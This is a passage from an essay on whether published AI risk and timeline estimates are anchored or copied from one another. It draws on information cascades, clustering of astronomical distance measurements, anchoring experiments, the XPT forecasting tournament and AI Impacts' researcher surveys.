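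Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and both are initially equally likely. Each forecaster privately sees one piece of evidence, which points to the correct answer 70% of the time. They announce "high" or "low" in turn, and everyone hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. A forecaster who finds the two equally likely when their turn comes tosses a coin.

The first forecaster has evidence for high risk and says "high". The second also says "high", either because her evidence points the same way or because it points to low risk and she tossed a coin to settle the conflict. Anyone who has heard both answers should now think high risk is about 75% likely. The third forecaster has evidence for low risk, but this only brings the probability down to 57%, so he says "high" too. He would have said so whatever his evidence was, so the fourth forecaster learns nothing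 from his answer. She and everyone after her are in the same position as he was, and they also say "high" whatever their evidence.

If the first two forecasters disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. Eventually two in a row will agree, and a cascade will begin. About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer. If 101 forecasters had published their evidence instead, most of that evidence would point the wrong way less than once in 10,000 times.

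Cascades are also fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. After a hundred people have said "high", the probability of high risk is still only 75%, because only the first two answers carried information. If one new piece of public evidence then points to low risk, the next forecaster's own evidence matters again, even if the new evidence is no better than what each person has in private. An outsider would see a long period of agreement and then an abrupt change after a modest piece of news.

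The model depends on people giving coarse answers. If the forecasters announced exact probabilities, the first would say 70%, and the second would say 84% if her evidence agreed and 50% if it didn't. The third could then work out what both had seen, so no evidence would be lost. AI risk estimates are numbers, so forecasters could in principle avoid cascades this way, but only if readers knew how much weight each forecaster had given to other people's estimates.

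### The distance to a neighbouring galaxy

Astronomers have tested for copying in measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small nearby galaxy whose distance they use to work out the distances to other galaxies. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 136,000 to 188,000 light years, a much wider spread than the stated errors implied. In 2001 a large project with the Hubble Space Telescope adopted a value of about 163,000 light years, with an error of about 5%, and most astronomers accepted it.

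Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, examined 31 later measurements and found that they agreed with the Hubble value too well. If the Hubble value was the true distance and the stated errors were right, about 21 measurements should have been within one stated error of it and 12 within half a stated error, but 27 and 21 were.

The chi-squared test gave only weak evidence of this clustering, with a value of 20.3 when about 31 was expected. Three discordant measurements contributed 14 of the 20.3. Because the test squares each distance, a few outliers can hide a tight cluster. Schaefer therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of results within any given distance of the centre. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, which should occur by chance about once in 430 times.

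Schaefer considered three explanations: that the astronomers had overstated their errors, that they had shared data, or that they had been drawn towards the Hubble value (the bandwagon effect). He thought it unlikely that astronomers using the same methods would go from understating their errors to overstating them in a couple of years. He also judged 29 of the 31 papers to be completely independent, which left the bandwagon effect. Like the experimenters Lawrence described, an astronomer can keep switching between reasonable choices of corrections and data until the answer looks right. Someone with an odd result may also delay publishing it, and a referee may examine it more harshly.

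For comparison, he used the Small Magellanic Cloud, whose distance astronomers measure by much the same methods but which the Hubble project had not covered. The median measurement of the larger galaxy was 1.24 stated errors from the Hubble value in 1997–1999 and only 0.43 from 2003 onwards. For the smaller galaxy, the median difference from the usual value rose from 1.0 to 1.2 stated errors. Better methods should have reduced the differences for both galaxies. The comparison is useful, but it relies on only five measurements of the smaller galaxy from the later period.

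De Grijs, Wicker and Bono (2014), in *Clustering of Local Group distances*, collected 233 measurements for the larger galaxy and rejected Schaefer's conclusion. They object mainly that his test requires independent results. Many of the measurements use Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim over a period that reveals their true luminosity. Of 37 Cepheid distances published between 2001 and 2009, 22 relied on large samples from one survey, OGLE II, which had released its catalogue in a convenient form in 1999. Many astronomers had also calibrated their results with the same satellite measurements of nearby stars. De Grijs and colleagues think the OGLE II catalogue explains the sudden agreement, allowing up to two years for astronomers to use it and publish. Schaefer had ruled this out because the OGLE data were available well before the change.

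Much of the dispute is about what counts as independent. A 2006 paper by Macri and colleagues took its relation between period and brightness from OGLE but calibrated it through a different galaxy. Schaefer noted the overlap and still treated the paper as independent, whereas de Grijs and colleagues counted it among those that relied on OGLE. There seems to be enough sharing of this kind to make Schaefer's figure of 1 in 430 too strong, but not enough to rule out copying. De Grijs and colleagues accept that there may have been some. Both sides think astronomers have favoured familiar answers, but they disagree about when. De Grijs and colleagues describe the pattern before 2002, when published distances tended to be either "short" or "long", as a typical example of publication bias.

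A later and better measurement doesn't settle the matter, as it did for the speed of light. In 2013 a team used pairs of stars that eclipse each other to get a distance almost identical to the Hubble value. If astronomers had been copying, they were copying a good number. (Schaefer has questioned the 2013 result as well, partly because he suspects another bandwagon.)

### How a shared calibration can look like copying

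Suppose that 14 astronomers each state an error of 10 units, which combines an error of 8 from a calibration they all share with an error of 6 from their own observations. (Independent errors combine by their squares, so 8² + 6² = 10².) An error in the calibration shifts all 14 results by the same amount, so the results differ only because of the observational errors of 6. The expected chi-squared is therefore (6/10)² × 13 = 4.7. This is nearly the same as for the B mesons, even though the astronomers did not copy each other's results.

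A shared calibration makes chi-squared too low only if the astronomers include the calibration's uncertainty in their stated errors. If they each stated an error of 6, chi-squared would be about 13, and their results would look independent even though they all had the same calibration error. For the Large Magellanic Cloud, 182 of the 233 distances came with statistical errors only, so a shared calibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shared stars are a better explanation, because astronomers who use the same stars also share any chance error from which stars are in the sample.

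The same difficulty affects measurements of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (Croft and Dailey, 2011) compared 637 published measurements of 12 quantities with the values that the WMAP satellite had established by 2011. Stated errors were about half as large as they should have been before 2000 and about right overall after that, except for measurements of dark energy's share of the universe. Of 28 such measurements published since 2003, only two were more than one stated error from the WMAP value, when about nine should have been. If the 28 were independent, this would have roughly a 1 in 450 chance of happening.

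Chi-squared for those 28 measurements was 22.7, which looks normal, but 16 of that came from a single result that differed from the WMAP value by four times its stated error. The other 27 contributed an average of only 0.26 each.

However, the measurements were not independent, because they came from about 11 groups. Some groups may also have used WMAP's earlier results as a prior, deliberately combining them with their own data. This is a legitimate way to get the best overall estimate, like forming an all-things-considered view, but the result is not a separate confirmation of WMAP. Croft and Dailey did not track which groups had used which prior, so they treat the agreement as a warning about possible bias, not as proof of it.

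They also describe a one-sided change in measurements of how unevenly matter is spread through the universe. Measurements based on galaxy clusters had fallen on both sides of the eventual value of 0.816, but after WMAP's first results in 2003, values below about 0.8 stopped appearing. Overstated error bars would not remove results from only one side. The pattern would appear if astronomers discarded low results, but also if they used WMAP's results as a prior or if the method really improved.

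### Most measurements disagree too much

These cases are unusual, because scientific results generally disagree by more than their stated errors would explain. Bailey's full study covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated errors. He compared the measurements of each quantity in pairs, dividing each difference by the pair's combined error. If errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five combined errors, but 2.4% did in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 2% in medicine.

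Astronomy has the same problem. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, tested 163 values of the Hubble constant, the universe's expansion rate. Chi-squared was about 576, more than three times the expected value, and he had to remove 27 of the measurements to get an acceptable result. Faerber and López-Corredoira (2020), in *A Chi-Squared Analysis of the Measurements of Two Cosmological Parameters Over Time*, found a chi-squared of more than 180 for 60 measurements of the unevenness of matter. Croft and Dailey noticed the low values disappearing for this same quantity.

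A high chi-squared doesn't prove that researchers worked independently. If true errors are twice the stated ones, the expected chi-squared is four times too high. If the researchers also give an anchor a weight of one half, the anchoring cuts chi-squared to a quarter. The two effects cancel, so the estimates appear independent and their stated errors appear accurate, though neither is true.

Estimates can also vary widely overall when members of rival groups copy others in their own group. For about 20 years, most values of the Hubble constant were near either 50 or 100, and the two camps' error bars were largely incompatible. Schaefer considers this one of the best-known bandwagons in astronomy, because researchers in each camp kept reporting values close to their own side's. The constant turned out to be around 70. The wide range of AI risk estimates could conceal the same pattern if worried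 people and sceptics each mostly read their own side.

Bailey found two hints that earlier results influence later ones. In some of his comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a sample of unknown age, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. In these blind comparisons, 35% of pairs differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty, compared with 16% in particle physics. Knowing the earlier results may have narrowed the spread in particle physics, but many of the blind comparisons were in fields such as toxicology, where uncertainty may be harder to judge. The better hint is that measurements in physics, but not in medicine, agreed more closely when they were published close together in time, as they would if each were drawn towards the previous one. Bailey says either expectations or shared methods could be responsible.

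### Applying these tests to AI estimates

Chi-squared needs several answers to the same question, each with a stated error, and AI risk estimates rarely meet either condition. Timelines are more promising, because a forecaster who gives a range of years has in effect stated an error. But forecasters who all rely on one METR report are in the same position as astronomers who all use the OGLE catalogue, and a low chi-squared would not show whether they had also copied one another. (Successive revisions by a single forecaster allow different tests, which don't require stated errors.)

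| Mechanism | Sign it leaves | Data needed to see it | Do published AI estimates supply the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards one famous number | Chi-squared far below the degrees of freedom, starting soon after the number appears | Answers to one question, with stated errors, from before and after | Rarely for risk, where stated errors are scarce; partly for timelines given as ranges |
| Pull towards the previous number | Drift in one direction; closer agreement between neighbours in time | A dated series of answers to one question by different people | Partly: the dates are public, but the questions differ |
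| Information cascade | Long agreement, then a sudden change after modest news | The order of answers, and what each person thought before seeing the others | Rarely, because few people publish an independent impression |
| Shared data or method | Close agreement that weakens among people who use different inputs | A list of the inputs behind each estimate | Only where authors set out their inputs |
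| Overstated errors | Low chi-squared, with results centred on the true value | Stated errors and a later, better value | No for risk; possible for timelines once the milestone has a date |
| Understated errors | Chi-squared far above the degrees of freedom | Answers to one question, with stated errors | Rarely for risk; partly for timelines |
| Withholding unusual results | Values missing from one side after a famous result | Unpublished estimates as well as published ones | No |

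## Experiments on how a number shown first changes the answer

Psychologists can test on a small scale whether a number shown first changes people's answers, by randomly assigning who sees which number. If the groups then give clearly different answers, the number is almost certainly the cause, because the groups should otherwise be alike. We can't make the same comparison for published AI risk estimates, because we can't see what other people would have published in the past few years without Hinton's 10–20%.

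Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Each participant watched them spin a wheel that was numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The number on the wheel gave no information about the true percentage, so the whole difference was due to anchoring rather than justified updating.

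The anchors were 55 points apart, and the medians were 20 points apart. In the simple model of copying used for the B mesons, the anchor's weight *w* is therefore 20/55, or 0.36.

People can also anchor on their own partial calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

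### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

Anchoring has replicated better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with thousands of participants in dozens of laboratories. Each participant read a true statement containing a number far too low or far too high, and then gave an estimate. The last column below gives the weight *w* that would produce the difference between the two groups' average answers.

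| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Average answer after low anchor | Average answer after high anchor | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | More than 100 | Fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | More than 200,000 | Fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | More than 2,000 | Less than 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
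| San Francisco to New York (miles) | More than 1,500 | Less than 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

The effect of these anchors is harder to interpret than that of the wheel. Someone who reads that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet may reasonably suspect that the experimenter chose a figure near the real one, so some of the shift could be a sensible inference from a misleading hint.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 2,601 measured effects. In the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, the average difference was 0.825 standard deviations, and it remained large after a correction for unpublished null results. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% without anchoring.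 The results varied a great deal between studies, and almost none of that variation was due to chance.

The effect was smaller, or disappeared, when the anchor was a random number, measured something else, or happened to be nearby. It was also smaller when people had incentives or help in avoiding the bias. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) tested a nearby number by asking people to predict sales of a new phone called either the P97 or the P17, and found higher predictions for the P97. But a commenter on the forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that a replication with a much larger sample found no effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in return for it, and found a moderate effect, smaller than the first experiments had suggested.

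The random number from the classic wheel experiment is one of the weaker kinds of anchor. A published AI risk estimate should influence forecasters more, because it answers the same question in the same units and people read it deliberately. But for the same reasons, the estimate carries some information, so a forecaster who moves towards it may be updating sensibly.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a real house and value it, using information packs that were identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The asking price therefore had a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students who did the same task. An asking price is some evidence of a house's value,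 but few of the agents listed it among their main considerations. AI forecasters who say they ignored other people's numbers could also be sincere but mistaken.

Psychologists don't have a good test of who resists anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 estimates that people had made after seeing an anchor. They found that existing measures of individual susceptibility were too unreliable to tell people apart, so a forecaster's score on such a test would be little help in judging whether their p(doom) was anchored.

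Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, which means they stop too early. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), and found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction like this. Another theory is that comparing the answer with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone who asks herself whether the risk from AI is above 10% might start by thinking of ways it could go wrong, whereas someone who starts from one in a million might think of reasons why killing everyone is hard. Both could then honestly give reasons for an estimate that the first number had influenced.

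### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The closest experiment on AI risk is a pair of public surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. Ezra Karger described them in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers recruited college graduates online and asked them for the probability of various disasters as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and Karger at first wondered whether the researchers had needed the specialists.

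The researchers then went back to the same people with examples of known probabilities, none of which concerned AI. These included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming a US president. This time respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

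The numbers in the examples may have acted as anchors. To check, the researchers repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability on the new list. This looks like anchoring, but Karger points out that these people may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low, and picked whichever number seemed to mean that. Their opinion would then be the same whichever list they saw, even though their answer would change.

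The format may also have affected the answers. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the usual range is roughly 5% to 95%, and "1 in X" odds for lotteries and freak accidents. A respondent who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 2% in a box marked with a percentage sign because 0.00001% looks strange there. If so, the percentage format also acts as an anchor, and there is no reason to treat the first answers as the natural ones.

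Respondents may also have had little idea what small probabilities mean. Karger thinks that people who give a low number often can't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. If so, the examples partly helped respondents put their existing beliefs into numbers. A person who learns that 1 in 300,000 is the risk of dying from lightning, and realises that this is closer to what she meant by "very unlikely", has expressed the same belief more accurately, which isn't anchoring.

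The surveys can't separate these causes, because the researchers added the examples and changed the format at the same time. They would have needed two more groups, one that saw the rare examples but answered in percentages and one that answered "1 in X" without seeing the examples. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed a similar test, in which some people would see the lightning and president examples as percentages and others would see odds only for fairly common events, the least likely being a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. Asking some people the original question twice would also help, since being asked again can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

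No one had given this test to superforecasters or AI experts when Karger spoke in 2024, though he said the institute might. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The gap between the two groups would nearly disappear, and both numbers would look negligible.

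The institute has since looked for better ways to ask about rare events. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until they are asked to think about it, and then overstate it. Morris proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Morris also suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, for example, being struck by lightning, which is very close to Tversky and Kahneman's procedure for producing anchoring. The simulated worlds could show whether the comparison helps or harms. By the time of Karger's interview, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure that this would hold up with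 more data.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT's participants did not end up close together after months of seeing one another's estimates, even though a few irrelevant examples can lower an answer by a factor of 600,000. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the tournament. They first made forecasts in private, then discussed them online in teams and revised them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the rewards for persuasion.

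The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private round to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

If each group had given the other's first median a weight of 0.4, which is typical of the laboratory results above, the experts would have ended at 3.8% and the superforecasters at 2.7%. The experts fell about that far, so some of them may have been anchored on the lower numbers. But the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, which is hard to reconcile with strong anchoring in both groups. Karger suggests that the experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments persuasive, or may have reacted to news of growing attention to AI safety.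 Dropouts could also have moved the median, because about half the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Some participants blame the format for the lack of agreement. In comments on the institute's announcement, they describe hastily written notes, waits of a week or more for a reply, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. These problems could explain why good arguments failed to persuade people, but they explain the lack of anchoring less well, since a number can anchor someone who hasn't read the argument beside it. The institute later ran a more intensive project with 22 people, chosen because they were either very worried or very sceptical. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and, by Karger's account, understood one another's arguments well. The worried group was at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they barely converged.

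The XPT is therefore good evidence that informed people with settled opinions don't drift towards any number they see, but weaker evidence about how they formed those opinions. Everyone gave a private forecast before the discussion began, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw the number on the wheel before they had thought about Africa. A forecaster who has already written down 0.5% has an anchor of her own, and sticking to it would look the same as resisting other people's numbers. Karger and colleagues favour a related explanation, that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, since nobody would be able to check a forecast about 2100 for decades.

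Many participants had also seen published estimates before they gave their first answer. The background material for the question on AI extinction listed seven earlier forecasts. Four were 5%, and none was above 10%. The experts' first median was 6%, close to the most common figure on the list. This could be a coincidence, or the experts and the earlier forecasters may have had similar reasons. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had taken 10% as the most alarmed position available and didn't want to go above it. The organisers gave everyone the same material, so there was no randomly chosen group without the list to allow a direct test of its effect.

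The discussions contain at least one clear case of people relying on a published number. Karger recalls experts who said they based their forecasts on an estimate in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 1 in 10. Superforecasters replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. That was a little harsh, because Ord had studied the subject for years and his opinion was worth something to people who hadn't. Still, the exchange suggests that the same number could strongly influence the experts and hardly affect the superforecasters.

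If so, anchoring could have pulled estimates together within each group while leaving the groups far apart, as with the two camps of astronomers who measured the Hubble constant. The two groups also had different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where people often discuss extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. But estimates varied widely within each group. Even excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction risk was about 100 billion times the lowest, and most of the AI experts' estimates ranged from around 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Any anchoring within the groups must have been weak for many of their members, though it could still have shifted the medians.

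### An audience at Harvard

People new to the subject may change their views more readily than the XPT's participants did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. The event's speaker and moderator ran the survey themselves. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and helping him explain his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

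Before and after the event, the audience gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

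Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The share who raised it fell to 39% of those with moderate familiarity and 22% of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so lower starting points don't explain the difference. This fits the XPT, where people with settled views hardly changed their estimates, though ten experts are too few to say much about experts in general.

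The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, at least 29 out of 35 would go up only about once in 17,000 times. But the lack of a control group makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from the setting. People had just spent an hour with a speaker whose book title includes the words "everyone dies", and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher answer, even anonymously. The audience was also not typical, since people chose to attend and not everyone who came answered both surveys.

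Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident on average, and that those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. They take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but people who move towards a confident speaker's view could also feel surer of it even if the speaker gave no good reasons. Newcomers would move most under either explanation, because people with little evidence of their own should give more weight to someone else's and are probably also easier to anchor.

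The answer ranges may also have influenced people. The lowest was "under 5%", so a person who thought the risk was 4% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 1 in 30 million. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip". Kestin and Soares adapted their question from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that gave AI researchers one of three differently worded questions about extinction. Researchers who got the version closest to the Harvard one typed in their own number, and their median was 5%. The Harvard audience's 50% before the talk was probably due more to who came and to the assumption that companies would be unrestrained than to the ranges, but nobody asked a second audience to type in a number.

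Researchers could separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of his implied number by giving the same talk to two randomly chosen audiences and changing only the probability the speaker states, say 10% for one and 90% for the other. A third audience could answer the survey twice without hearing the talk. If the first two audiences gave very different estimates, the difference would be due to the number, since both would have heard the same arguments. Part of the difference could still be justified updating rather than anchoring.

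## Surveys and lists of AI estimates: do the numbers cluster, and do they move?

Laboratory experiments on anchoring last only minutes, but surveys that repeat the same question can show whether a published number still influences people years later. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It received 738 responses in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

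For one question, researchers assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as people flourishing much more than now, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. They also estimate when such machines will be feasible and when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the first three surveys.

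| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of the same | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of machines better at every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

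The full title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again.

### Why the median stayed at 5%

Researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in three consecutive surveys, even though their forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The published 5% may have anchored later answers. Researchers may also have rounded vague beliefs to a familiar number, or their opinions of the risk may not have changed.

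The spread of answers changed between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that opinions shifted. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That ten-point drop is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opinion had also shifted before 2022. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share who thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

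Rounding can explain why the median didn't reflect any of this. In 2023, 42% of researchers gave less than 5% and 38% gave 10% or more, so the middle answer came from the 20% in between, most of whom presumably wrote exactly 5%. In 2022, 48% gave 10% or more, and if another 3% of researchers had done so, the median would probably have doubled to 10%. When people choose from a few round numbers, the median can stay at one of them through large changes of opinion and then jump to the next.

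The 2023 survey contains such a jump. AI Impacts also asked the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that the Harvard survey later adapted, and 47% of researchers gave at least 10%, with a median of 5%. Another group answered a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 51% gave at least 10%, with a median of 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The four-point difference in the share giving at least 10% may well be chance, but it was enough to double the median.

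The surveys' dates can't get stuck in this way. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%, so almost any change in anyone's answer moves that year a little. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The risk estimate stayed at 5% while the date moved partly because the 5% is a median and the date comes from an average. The average risk estimate also moved, falling by about a third in a year.

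Rounding probably didn't turn tiny probabilities into 5%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* says. The question also doesn't always produce a median of 5%. In 2019 another team asked it of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median answer from 524 respondents was 2%. The 5% from 2016 was already public by then, so it can't have influenced the field very strongly.

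### What respondents knew about earlier results

AI Impacts' survey questions don't quote earlier results, but its invitations linked to them. In 2023 the links led to the abstract of the paper on the 2016 survey, which is all about dates, and to a page about the 2022 survey that mentions extinction only some way down. Many researchers had also taken an earlier survey or read about one, and the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The median dates moved while the median risk estimates stayed put, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the links had anchored people.

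AI Impacts doesn't compare people who knew the earlier median with people who didn't. The nearest substitute is a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. The second group is more likely to have come across the published 5%, yet its median was further away. (It is also more likely to have come across higher numbers, such as Ord's 10%.)

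Two of the paper's figures for this group can't both be right. In one table, 71% of those who had thought most gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, but another table gives the same group a median of 5% on the same question. The 71% is probably the mistake, because it is also hard to fit with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%.

In 2023 AI Impacts added authors from four more publications to its survey, who were less likely to have seen an earlier one. Their estimate of when machines would outperform humans at every task was within about three months of the other respondents', and their views in general were similar. The 2016 survey was AI Impacts' first, so its respondents could not have copied 5% from an earlier one. Anchoring on the published median is therefore unlikely to explain why it persisted, though some individuals may have remembered the number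 and repeated it.

The dates look more like the graphs of physical constants, with a plateau followed by a jump. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040–2050. The date in AI Impacts' surveys was then 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, before it jumped to 2047 in 2023. But a plateau of only two points is weak evidence of copying. Over the same six years, the date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later, although only 97 and 202 people answered that question, so part of the change may be noise. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is also an obvious cause of the jump, and researchers who brought their dates forward after seeing it were updating on evidence.

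### A 69-year gap between two similar questions

In 2023, researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined date of 2047, while those asked about occupations gave 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

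AI Impacts doesn't know the reason. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that machines might not be able to do for a century has a reason to give a late date and may also have an anchor for it.

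The answer format also affected the estimates. AI Impacts asked half the researchers how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. It gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probability by each one. The 50% point for machines outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. This difference was larger than the change in the estimate over the year in which ChatGPT appeared.

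People with a firm date in mind would not be so easily influenced. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive, and the typical respondent finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes. Many were probably working out an answer for the first time. That should make them easy to anchor, but the closest anchors are in the questionnaire itself rather than in an article they read last year. A survey like this is therefore better evidence of how wording affects researchers' answers than of how researchers influence one another.

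### Who answers, and who refuses

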